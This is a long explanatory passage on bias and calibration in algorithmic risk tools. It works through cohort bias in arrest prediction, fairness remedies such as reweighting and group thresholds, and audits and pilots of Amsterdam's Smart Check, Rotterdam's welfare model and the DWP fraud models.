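*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption on 1,057 people from a long-running study of Chicago children. The researchers fitted models to people born between 1979 and 1988, then used them to predict which people born in the mid-1990s would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24. One model was a logistic regression on six familiar risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used lasso, the method behind the Allegheny tool, on 35 factors. Ridge regression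 and random forests gave similar results.

To measure calibration, they fitted a line of the form

observed arrest rate = slope × predicted probability

A slope of 1 means that predictions are right on average. For the older cohort, the slopes were 0.97 and 0.99. For the younger cohort they were 0.53 for the logistic regression and 0.64 for the lasso. With a slope of 0.53, a predicted risk of 40 percent corresponds to an actual rate of about 21 percent, so the prediction is 89 percent too high (1/0.53 = 1.89). The slopes for each racial group give these figures:

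| Overprediction for people born in the mid-1990s | Logistic regression | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 89% | 56% |
| White and other | 122% | 79% |
| Latino | 104% | 61% |
| Black | 67% | 43% |

The groups are small, so their order could be due to chance. But both models overpredicted heavily for all three, and a test that compared only races within one cohort would not have shown this. *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories*, an earlier study, had already found that differences between cohorts didn't vary significantly by race or sex.

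Robert Sampson, one of the four researchers, draws on the Chicago study in his 2026 book *Marked by Time*, where he puts the overprediction at more than 50 percent. Next Big Idea Club's *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility* gives his figure as nearly 90 percent. The lower figure is consistent with the lasso and the higher one with the logistic regression. Sampson also reports that people in the 1980s cohort with high self-control had the same arrest rate at age 20 as people in the 1990s cohort with low self-control.

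Sampson reports in Vital City that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90 percent between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder by nearly 100 percent. Montana and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the difference between cohorts about equally to behavior and policing. Leaving drug arrests out of the outcome hardly changed their results.

Scaling every prediction down would correct the average, but the predictors' weights had changed too. Having a single caregiver was a much stronger predictor of arrest in the younger cohort. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older cohort and more in the younger one. Low self-control and being male predicted arrest about equally well in both. Models fitted to the two cohorts each identified the quarter of younger people at highest risk, and these groups overlapped by only 53 percent, averaged over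 eight comparisons. Some of that difference is probably noise, since any two models fitted to different small samples will differ somewhat.

The 89 percent figure can't be applied directly to a court's tool, because the study followed a cross-section of Chicago children, not defendants, and tested models the researchers had built themselves. Court tools also rely heavily on criminal history. When Montana and colleagues added arrests at 17 or 18 to their models and predicted arrests from 19 to 24, the overprediction fell to 67 percent for the logistic regression and 35 percent for the lasso. They call for the same test on people already in the justice system. Elsewhere, the error could run in the other direction, since a tool fitted in years of low crime would underpredict if crime rose.

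Agencies keep tools long enough for differences between birth cohorts to matter. Until 2020, New York City's pretrial agency used a tool developed in 2003. A defendant who was 20 in 2019 was about four when it was developed.

### Predictions that outlive a reform

A law or a new service can make a risk tool out of date within months, while social change takes decades to do so. For example, a county that starts sending text reminders, or helping people travel to court, makes its defendants more likely to appear. A tool fitted to records from before the change will keep predicting the old rate of missed hearings. Koepke and Robinson (2018), in *Danger Ahead*, call such outdated forecasts "zombie predictions." Judges who rely on them may detain people because of a risk that the reform has already reduced.

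A reform can also make a tool underestimate risk. In the earlier bail example, 20 percent of the group B defendants whom judges released missed court. If a new law released the whole group, the rate would be 30 percent. A county that ends cash bail and introduces reminders in the same year could see both effects, and nobody could tell from the old records which would be larger.

### Testing for each problem

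The auditor tabulates the outcome rate at each score, the FPR and the FNR for several age bands chosen in advance. Bands should be narrow at the young end, where risk changes fastest, and wider at the older end, where there are fewer people. Only 6 percent of the people Silver and colleagues studied were 56 or over. That is about 145 people for each year of age, which is too few for a reliable AUC at any single age. A regression that treats age as a number, as theirs did, guards against a result that depends on where the bands begin and end.

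Evaluators can also compare people just on either side of a fixed cutoff in the scoring. The PSA, for example, adds two points for youth until age 23. If 22-year-olds and 23-year-olds with the same record have nearly the same rate of new arrests, the two-point difference has no basis in behavior.

One year of records can't separate the effects of age and year of birth, because everyone who was 20 in 2024 was born around 2004. The auditor needs people of the same age from different years. The auditor fits the model on earlier years, tests it on later ones, and calculates the slope of observed on predicted rates for each age band. A random holdout sample can't replace the later cases because it comes from the same years as the fitting data. Refitting the model on the later cases shows whether the predictors' weights have changed or only the baseline risk. If a tool is already in use and its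 developers won't share the fitting data, the auditor can still compare outcome rates for people with the same score and age in successive years.

Error rates alone are a poor check here. Suppose the real risk of every young person in the invented example halves but the tool's scores stay the same. The FPR rises only from 39 to 46 percent, and the FNR doesn't change. Yet the PPV falls from 48 to 24 percent, and none of the 500 young people the tool flags has a real risk above 30 percent, although the threshold is 40. The AUC would also reveal little, because the ranking hasn't changed.

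Any test of this kind must wait for outcomes, so in December 2026 an auditor who counts new arrests over three years can use only people released by December 2023. After a reform, it makes sense to start with a shorter period, for example by comparing missed hearings in the first six months after release for people released before and after the reform. Montana and colleagues' simplest proposal is to update the tool often. They also suggest giving recent cases more weight when refitting it, or adding measures of the social conditions that affect a whole cohort, though the neighborhood census figures they tried made no difference.

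## Correcting a disparity and checking what the correction costs

Refitting a tool on recent cases can correct errors caused by changes over time, but it won't necessarily close a gap between groups in the same year. Remedies for such a gap can be applied at different points between the training records and the flag.

| Remedy | Criterion it serves most directly | When it needs group membership |
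|---|---|---|
| Better data or predictors | Accuracy in every group | Only to test the result |
| Reweighting the training cases | Equal flagging rates | When fitting |
| A fairness constraint | Whichever one the developers write in | When fitting |
| New scores or a separate model for each group | Calibration within groups | When fitting and when scoring |
| Calibration on many overlapping groups | Calibration within every listed group | When fitting and when scoring |
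| A separate threshold for each group | Equalized odds, or one of its two halves | When setting the thresholds and when flagging |

### Why deleting race or postcode seldom works

People often suggest the simpler remedy of deleting race, or a postcode that stands in for it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this ineffective because of "redundant encodings," other recorded facts that a model can use to predict the deleted one.

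In the earlier example of groups A and B, the tool used only past contact, not group membership, yet its FPR was 14 percent in group A and 48 percent in group B. Group B made up 22 percent of the people with a past contact and 6 percent of those without one, so contact partly indicated group membership. Removing every variable that differs between groups would leave little to predict with.

Before the Bureau of Prisons began using PATTERN, the Justice Department removed two items that critics thought would widen racial gaps, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Predicting Recidivism*. One was age at first arrest. The Department of Justice's *First Step Act Annual Report* (2022) acknowledges differential prediction by race in all three versions that followed.

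The remaining items still differ by race. Among men released in fiscal 2018, 83 percent of white men, 69 percent of Black men and 57 percent of Hispanic men had a high school diploma or its equivalent, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023). In WABE's *Justice Department works to curb racial bias*, the law professor Melissa Hamilton argues that a tool using criminal history, prison discipline and education will almost inevitably produce disparities unless it corrects for bias in the institutions that produce those records.

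### Better data

The agency in the example could start recording why each contact happened. Suppose that 350 of the 500 people in group B with a contact were requesting help, that 35 of those 350 have the outcome, and that nobody in group A has a contact of this kind. Of the other 150 people in group B, 65 have the outcome, or 43 percent, which is close to the 40 percent in group A.

A tool that uses the reason for contact, but not the group, flags only those 150 people in group B. The group's FPR falls from 48 to 10 percent and its PPV rises from 20 to 43 percent. But its FNR still rises, from 43 to 63 percent, because the tool no longer flags the 35 people who asked for help and had the outcome.

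This remedy doesn't require treating anyone differently by group, but it takes time, and the agency has to ask more questions about people's lives. The new fact also has to be equally reliable for both groups.

### Reweighting the training cases

Reweighting makes some past cases count more than others when the computer fits the model. In the most common version, each case gets the weight

weight = share of everyone with that outcome / share of the person's own group with that outcome

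*Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) tested reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets for each of six combinations of group size and base rate. In one combination, a minority made up 20 percent of the population and had a base rate of 13.5 percent, against 10 percent for the majority, so the overall rate was 10.7 percent. Reweighting counted each minority member with the outcome as 10.7/13.5, or 0.79, of a case and each one without it as 1.03. Both groups have the same base rate in the weighted data, so the model learns to give them more similar scores.

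The gap in false negative rate (FNR) between the groups fell from about 10 percentage points to 2, but about three quarters of that change came from the minority's FNR rising from 30.7 to 36.8 percent. This increase meant 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an agency tracking only accuracy would not have noticed the additional missed cases.

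Reweighting harms the smaller group more because the weights pull both groups toward the overall rate, which mostly reflects the majority's rate. When the minority had the lower base rate, reweighting cut its false negative rate by 11 points. Ionescu and colleagues gave their models group membership as an input and used only correct outcomes. But if an agency's records undercount one group's cases, raising that group's scores may correct a real error.

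Reweighting has almost no effect for groups A and B because their base rates, 16 and 17.5 percent, are so close that every weight is near 1. The score for a contact moves from 35.7 to 35.6 percent. Amsterdam reweighted the data for Smart Check, and the gap by nationality reversed in the pilot that followed.

### A fairness constraint during fitting

Developers can also change what the computer minimizes. *FairReweighing* (2025) describes methods that build fairness into the fitting objective, for example by minimizing

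total error + λ × gap between the groups

where the developers choose λ, the price of a point of gap. Alternatively, they can set a limit on the error and look for the smallest gap within it. The tool need not know anyone's group once it is in use.

That advantage is also a limitation. Suppose the tool for groups A and B flags a share *a* of people with a contact and a share *b* of people without one. Among people without the outcome, 14 percent of group A and 48 percent of group B have a contact. The groups' FPRs therefore differ by (*a* − *b*) × 34 percentage points, which is zero only if *a* equals *b*. A strict constraint that the FPRs be equal would force the tool to ignore contact and flag people at random.

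A constraint works better when the records contain many facts, because many sets of weights can then predict about equally well. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, used this for RisCanvi, a tool that has scored prisoners in Catalonia since 2009. Prison staff use its scores when they advise on parole and prison conditions. It predicts whether someone will return to prison within five years to serve a new sentence. Among people released in 2019, RisCanvi failed to flag 84 percent of those who returned.

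Singh and Castillo first wrote an algorithm that applied the legal definition of recidivism to label 17,542 past releases, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. They fitted a points scale with whole-number weights, then searched among scales with at most one percentage point more error for the one with the smallest gaps by age, sex and nationality. On the 2019 releases, the largest gap in either error rate was about 5 percentage points, compared with 15 for RisCanvi.

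The search accounts for only part of this result, because the new points scales already had average gaps of 2.5 points in FPR and 5.9 points in FNR on those releases before it. The figures for women are also uncertain. If women made up the same share of the 1,881 releases in 2019 as of the whole dataset, there were only about 70 of them, too few to measure a 5-point gap.

### When equally good models disagree

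The search produced 78 points scales with similar accuracy and similar gaps, any of which the prisons could have adopted. A prisoner might reasonably ask whether another scale would have rated them differently.

For most prisoners, the choice of scale wouldn't change the prediction. Nearly 70 percent of people in the test got the same prediction from all 78 scales, and two scales picked at random agreed about a random person 91 percent of the time. Scales that are each wrong about 35 percent of the time, roughly the error rate here, could have agreed as little as 54 percent of the time if their mistakes fell on different people. The scales' weights also varied considerably, so they weren't near copies of each other.

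The remaining 30 percent are about 560 people, most of them close to the threshold. The choice of scale could determine whether they are flagged. The scales still agree more than the 101 models in the earlier COMPAS experiment did, though each of those models used a different sample of the records.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the 78 scales produces, because they believe doubt should favor the person facing punishment. Compared with the ordinary points scale, this lowered the FPR from 43 to 28 percent and raised the FNR from 17 to 31 percent. Among the 2019 releases, it would have wrongly flagged about 200 fewer people and missed 77 more. Singh and Castillo compared this policy with combining the scales and with picking one at random, but not with raising a single scale's threshold, which would also reduce false positives and increase misses.

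### New scores for each group

If the same score corresponds to different levels of risk in different groups, developers can recalibrate the tool for each group or fit separate models. Either correction disadvantages people whose scores rise. For example, PATTERN underpredicts risk for Native American men, so recalibrating it for them would put more of them above the threshold and increase their false positive rate, which is already 41 percent.

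Refitting makes every score correct for groups A and B, but nobody in group B then scores above 20 percent. With a threshold of 30 percent, the tool flags nobody in group B, so that group's false positive rate falls to zero and its false negative rate rises to 100 percent.

If a flag leads to an investigation, 400 people in group B avoid an unnecessary one, but all 175 with the outcome go undetected. If a flag leads to help, none of those 175 people receives it. Recalibration can't supply a missing predictor, such as the reason for the contact.

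The same limit applies to a more ambitious method called multicalibration. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) requires scores to be calibrated for every group on a long list of overlapping groups, such as men, women, young women, and Black men with no convictions. An algorithm searches for a group and a score where the observed rate differs from the score by more than a tolerance α. It changes those people's scores to the observed rate and searches again. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least α² times the share of people it affects, so the process must end if the groups aren't too small.

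The paper proves that this is feasible for any collection of large groups, and that the final model need be only slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. Agencies may still have too few cases to check every group. PATTERN's 60 combinations of race, sex and age would make 600 cells with ten score bands. Checking a rate near 40 percent to within 5 points in every cell would take about 220,000 people, more than five times the number in the 2024 PATTERN review. Broader overlapping groups need fewer cases, but the scores for a rare combination can still go unchecked.

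### A separate threshold for each group

Hardt and colleagues change how the agency uses the model's scores without changing the model. The agency calculates each group's FPR and FNR at every possible threshold. It can then equalize either rate by choosing a threshold for each group at which that rate is the same. Equalizing both usually requires making some decisions at random, for instance by flagging a random half of the people with a particular score. The agency needs only scores, outcomes and group membership, so it can use this method even if the vendor keeps the formula secret, provided the law allows different thresholds by group.

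With a single fact to go on, groups A and B show how expensive equalized odds can be:

| Rule | FPR in A and B | FNR in A and B | People with the outcome flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 14% and 48% | 50% and 43% | 820 |
| Scores refitted for each group | 14% and 0% | 50% and 100% | 720 |
| Equal FPRs | 14% and 14% | 50% and 83% | 749 |
| Equalized odds at the same FPR | 14% and 14% | 83% and 83% | 272 |

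To equalize the FPRs, the agency flags a random 29 percent of the people in group B who have a contact. To equalize the FNRs as well, it has to make its predictions for group A as poor as those for group B, by flagging a random 20 percent of the people in A who have a contact and 13 percent of those who don't. Only 18.5 percent of the people it flags then have the outcome, barely above the base rate. An agency that considers 30 percent the right threshold would do better to flag nobody.

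Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in this, because when a tool predicts badly for one group, equalized odds puts the burden on the agency, which gives it a reason to collect better data. If the agency in the example recorded the reason for each contact, the tool would find 653 people instead of 272 under equalized odds at the same FPR. Until then, though, much of the harm falls on people outside the agency, such as victims or those who needed help.

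Which group faces the stricter rule can depend on the criterion. In Broward County, equalizing FPRs would mean a higher COMPAS threshold for Black defendants. But the most accurate rule Benger and Ligett found for giving predictions the same meaning in both groups flags Black defendants with scores of 5 or more. For white defendants, the nearest simple threshold to that rule is 6. Moving white defendants to a threshold of 6 would widen the gap in FPR.

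### How group thresholds perform on real data

Real tools use more facts than the invented one, and correcting them often has a smaller downside. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba and Rodolfa (2021) tested several corrections on four public policy problems. Many gave inconsistent results, but setting a separate threshold for each group reliably removed the disparities.

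*Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) includes models that each select 500 people for a mental health program for jail inmates. Before correction, the share of white people in need whom the models selected was 40 to 100 percent larger than the share of Black people in need whom they selected. Separate thresholds for each group made the two shares nearly equal, and about as many of the 500 places went to people in need as before. Some white people must have lost a place to Black people with lower scores.

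*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) reports mixed results for one widely available program for setting group thresholds. Narla ran the program in eight evaluations, from criminal justice to farm lending, with two or three models in each. When Narla used it to equalize flagging rates, it narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where the gap had been below 5.

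All five cases in which the correction failed to narrow a large gap depended on how Narla ran the test. Four came from tiny groups, because the measure compares the most and least flagged groups, however small they are. The COMPAS test data, for example, included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, the correction narrowed the gap in all four cases. In the fifth, on students' grades, Narla had chosen the thresholds on the same records used to fit the model, which the model had nearly memorized. Those thresholds widened the gap from 24 points to 36, while thresholds chosen on separate records cut it to 1.

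When the correction failed on small gaps, it widened them only slightly, by 0.1, 1.1 and 2.2 points. But with equalized odds as the program's target, one farm-lending model's gap in error rates grew from 7 to 18 points. An agency with a small gap therefore has little to gain from this correction and could widen the gap by applying it.

A correction can close the gap between groups by flagging far more people in all of them. One consumer loan model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the poorest quarter of borrowers as for the richest. After the correction the ratio was 0.97, but the model now predicted default for about 40 percent of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4 percent, when only 20 percent actually defaulted. Some of that increase arose because the correction program used a different accuracy target from the original model. An auditor who looked only at the ratio would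 have missed the increase. A proper check counts the people flagged, wrongly flagged and missed in each group, before and after the correction, on records that were not used to choose the correction.

### Moving one threshold for everyone

An agency can also raise or lower the threshold for everyone, without knowing anyone's group. In April 2022 the US attorney general raised the score that separates low from medium risk on PATTERN's general recidivism scale. Prisoners who score below it can earn 15 days of credit instead of 10 for every 30 days of programs, and can use their credits to leave prison early.

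The Department of Justice estimated the effect from men released in fiscal 2016 and 2017:

| Share of men rated minimum or low risk | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White | 55.7% | 65.2% |
| Black | 31.7% | 43.1% |
| Hispanic | 51.0% | 64.4% |
| Native American | 21.7% | 33.8% |
| Asian | 70.0% | 78.9% |

The department reported that the ratio of the white share to the Black share fell from 1.76 to 1.42, but its own percentages give 1.51 rather than 1.42. The difference between the two shares barely changed, from 24 to 22 percentage points. The disparity among men who stayed above the threshold grew. Black men had been 1.54 times as likely as white men to be above it and were now 1.64 times as likely. The change was small for women because about four in five were already rated minimum or low risk.

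More men in every group became eligible, which is a benefit whichever ratio one prefers. The risk falls on possible victims, because the newly eligible men had higher scores than those already eligible. In the enlarged lower-risk group, 28 percent of men recidivated within three years.

The department conceded that the change wouldn't directly correct differential prediction. Overprediction for Black men was 2 to 3 points in the data behind the decision and 6.6 points among men released in fiscal 2019. The National Institute of Justice found that, under the new threshold, the false positive rate for Black men released in fiscal 2018 was 39 percent, still about twice the 19 percent for white men.

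The separate violence scale limits what further changes to the general threshold could achieve. The violence scale's thresholds stayed the same, and a prisoner must rate minimum or low on both scales to qualify without a warden's approval. On the violence scale, 56 percent of the Black men released in fiscal 2018 rated medium or high, compared with 35 percent of the white men. No more than 44 percent of those Black men could have qualified without a warden's approval, however far the department raised the general threshold.

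## Running a pilot before the scores count

A correction that works on past records can fail on new cases, so a tool is worth piloting before anyone acts on its scores. The best-documented pilot is that of Amsterdam's Smart Check, a tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city gave journalists its models and documents and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

### What Amsterdam built

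Amsterdam's caseworkers read each welfare application and send suspicious ones to an investigations department. More than half of those investigations find nothing wrong, according to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check to take over the first screening. Lighthouse Reports found three aims in the internal documents: to investigate fewer people while rejecting a larger share of those investigated, to avoid bias against vulnerable groups, and to do better than caseworkers.

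The model used 15 facts about each applicant, including earlier benefit claims, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcode. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations. More than half carried the label "worth investigating," whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7 percent of people. A model fitted to such records treats problems as common. Suppose that 7 percent of ordinary applications deserve an investigation, and that they resemble the ones in the training data. If half the training cases had the label, the real odds for someone scoring exactly 0.56 are

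0.56/0.44 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096

which is a chance of about 9 percent. To have an even chance of finding something, the city would have needed a threshold of 0.93.

### One model, several verdicts

The city chose the false positive share as its fairness criterion, which is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the total number of people in that group. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, and they thought the false discovery rate was more about efficiency. The false positive share is also practical because an agency can calculate it without knowing the outcomes of people it didn't flag.

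Lighthouse published these figures for the first model:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive share (the city's criterion) | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| FPR | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse than Dutch applicants on the first three measures but better on the last. Their FPR is 70 percent higher, but their false positive share is only 29 percent higher.

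The two measures differ because the false positive share also depends on the base rate. These figures imply that 60 percent of the non-Dutch applicants and 47 percent of the Dutch ones were worth investigating, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants could be flagged wrongly. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70 percent, it would have met its own criterion, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have had a 34 percent chance of being flagged, against 26 percent for a Dutch one. Base rates this high suggest that the figures come from selected past cases rather than ordinary applications.

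### Tests without consequences

The City of Amsterdam published *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide to bias in AI systems, in May 2022. That month, the city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. It wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women.

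The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers' errors were in the opposite direction, against Dutch nationals and women.

Developers then reweighted the training cases by Western and non-Western nationality. Afterwards the two groups had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 percent more accurate than the caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates had grown. The model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people before the reweighting, and that gap, which the city hadn't looked for, had grown too.

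According to the City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the tool's entry in a public register of algorithms, the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

### The live pilot

Smart Check screened every incoming application, nearly 1,600 of them, from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports, or from April to July according to the register. The city had hoped for fewer investigations, but the number rose, and they were hardly more likely than before to find something. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to the fall of 2024.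 The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

Accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications independently. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a human also reviewed each one. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with nothing to compare the model to. The register entry fits Lighthouse's version better, because it describes an enforcement employee checking applications that the model had already flagged.

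### Why did the bias reverse?

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low because problems were much more common in the training data than in real life. A low threshold would explain the extra investigations, and the city could have fixed it easily, but it doesn't explain the reversal well.

Chance is a plausible explanation for the gap. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11 percent of them and 9 percent of the men, a ratio of 1.22. The 95 percent interval for the difference would run from about 1 point lower for women to 5 points higher. At the same ratio, the interval would exclude zero only if the model had wrongly flagged about a fifth or more of all applicants. The city also compared several pairs of groups, which made a chance gap in at least one of them more likely.

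The applicants may also have changed. The earlier applications dated from the pandemic, and people who applied in the summer of 2023 may have had different living arrangements or finances. Because no caseworkers screened the same applications, the city couldn't tell a change in the applicants from a fault in the model.

Reweighting may have overcorrected for nationality. The gap between men and women also reversed, although reweighting didn't target sex. That reversal may have been a side effect. If reweighting raised parents' scores, and most full-time parents on welfare are women, it would have raised many women's scores too.

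A fourth possibility is that the labels were biased. Enforcement staff decided whether a flag was wrong, and they knew which method had produced it. The pilot wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, as caseworkers had. Staff may have cleared these groups more readily, or others less readily, whichever method had flagged them. The published results can't rule this out.

The journalists' data also have limits. European privacy law kept them from seeing individual records, so they sent code to the city and got back totals for one characteristic at a time, which meant they couldn't check combined groups such as migrant women. The city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test cases, and some of its figures for the reweighted model didn't match those in its bias report.

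### Whether to continue

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another 12 months of testing, and he conceded that the city couldn't be certain the model wasn't discriminating. Groot Wassink thought he couldn't have defended a pilot that showed such bias. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that stopping was also a choice, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whom the city had found to be biased. Amsterdam promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

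Other critics thought the pilot should never have begun. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes benefit recipients, persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) calls the council's input valuable. But in March 2022 the council had asked the city to abandon the experiment, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, doubted that it is ever acceptable for officials to judge people by predictions. He also warned that equal treatment by nationality could hide unequal treatment of migrant women.

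De Koning was right that 1,600 applications were too few to settle the question of bias. But the tool had also failed at its main purpose, which was to reduce investigations. A longer test would not have answered the council's objection either, because that objection would apply to an unbiased model too.

### Tools that agencies examined too late

Amsterdam ran a pilot before committing to its tool. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) notes that independent evaluations of tools already in use are scarce. The known cases show that errors can go unnoticed.

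From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model, which had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50 percent better than random selection. About half of the training cases involved a violation, intended or not, compared with 21 percent in a random sample of recipients. Age was the most important input, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative set would have included about 880.

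The developers had written a script to check whether the model selected some groups too often, and Rotterdam confirmed that it never used the script. In Lighthouse's test, the model flagged the same people 2.2 times as often when they were listed as having poor Dutch rather than good Dutch. Lighthouse couldn't calculate error rates because it didn't have outcomes for each person. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after other internal checks found bias that it couldn't remove. When Lighthouse published its findings in 2023, the city was already designing a replacement but declined to share the details.

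In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax administration used a self-learning model from 2013 to 2019 to pick out possibly fraudulent applications, according to *AI Debris* (2026). A parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2020 that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The Pulitzer Center's article gives a figure of nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

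It is still unclear how much the model contributed, because officials also chose parents to investigate in other ways. The model's inputs included whether a person was Dutch. A pilot that counted wrongful flags by nationality might have revealed the problem years earlier, but it would not have stopped the repayment demands that put families in debt.

### The British benefit models

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a fraud-detection model for Universal Credit advances since 2021–22. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that an internal analysis from February 2024 found disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The analysis became public only through a freedom of information request. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that the department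 agreed to publish such analyses after criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

The assessment DWP published in July 2025 covers a year of requests and gives two ratios for each group. The first compares how often the model referred people to staff. The second compares how often staff then refused the advance. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance.

| Group and comparison | Referred | Referral correct |
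|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, against 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54, against 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65, against 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, against single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness, against none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP describes the outcome for non-UK nationals as equivalent because staff refused about the same share of referred requests from them as from UK nationals. Amsterdam's criterion leads to a different conclusion, because if the model refers a group 2.27 times as often and those referrals are right no more often, it wrongly refers at least 2.27 times as large a share of that group. For people aged 55 to 65, the ratio is above 2.8.

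Referrals of couples were correct only a quarter as often as referrals of single claimants, yet the department calls the result for couples good because both of their ratios are below 1. If more than about 21 percent of the referrals of single claimants were correct, the model wrongly referred a larger share of couples than of single claimants, even though it referred couples less often overall.

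DWP concluded that there was minimal concern about discrimination, kept the model running and promised to retrain it. The median delay for people whom staff then approved was one day, so the harm from each wrong referral may be small. But DWP could test only one legally protected characteristic, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its equality questions. Amnesty International, quoted in Trendall's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (2026), argued that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

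The benefits look modest. DWP put the model's direct savings at under £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests, in a letter to the committee. It sent the committee another letter about the model's effectiveness in July 2026. In August the IMA, the watchdog for EU citizens' rights, closed its own inquiry without further action.

DWP has also piloted similar models for other risks, such as undeclared partners, self-employment and savings, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes internal documents that show disparities in pilot models too. In November 2026, DWP was testing a model for choosing existing claims to review, so it has another chance to publish error rates by group before the scores count.

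### Score silently first

A sound pilot begins with silent scoring, in which the tool scores every new application but nobody handling them sees the results. This shows how many people the tool would flag in ordinary intake, so the agency can set the threshold before a bad one harms anyone.

Reviewers then check the applications the tool would have flagged, those the caseworkers flagged, and a random sample of the rest. Amsterdam's test on past applications rechecked only those the model had flagged, so it gave little information about what the model missed. Reviewers should check on paper where possible, because a home visit is a burden even if no penalty can follow. A paper check will miss some problems, whether the tool or the caseworkers flagged the application.

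Reviewers shouldn't know which kind of case they have. DWP, for example, mixes randomly chosen low-risk requests with an equal number of high-risk ones, and doesn't tell staff the score or that the model made the referral. An agency that copies this must weight the two halves by their real shares before comparing them with the model's referrals. An unweighted average could make the model look at most twice as effective as the sample, so DWP's reported figure of 2.9 presumably includes such weights.

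### Then compare at random

If the silent phase goes well, the agency can let the scores count for a random half of new applications and leave the other half to caseworkers. A change in who applies will then affect both halves equally. Had Amsterdam done this, a gap only in the model's half would have suggested that the model was the cause, and a gap in both would have suggested that the cause was the applicants or the staff who judged them. The agency still needs a random sample of unflagged applications from each half to estimate the false negative rates.

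### Count people in every group

The size of the pilot should follow from the smallest gap that would change the decision. This table gives the number of applicants needed in each of two groups for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap in the false positive share:

| How much more often the tool wrongly flags the second group | If it wrongly flags 4% of the first | If it wrongly flags 10% of the first |
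|---|---|---|
| Twice as often | 550 | 200 |
| 1.5 times | 1,900 | 680 |
| 1.22 times | 8,600 | 3,200 |

The 4 percent column is close to what would happen if caseworkers flagged 7 percent of people and were wrong about a little over half of them. With about 800 men and 800 women, Amsterdam's pilot could have detected a doubling, but it was far too small to detect a gap of 22 percent. At the same pace, De Koning's extra year would have brought in about 6,400 applications, just enough to detect that gap in the 10 percent column and much too few in the 4 percent column. Smaller groups take longer still, because if a tenth of applicants belong to a group, finding 550 of them takes 5,500 applications.

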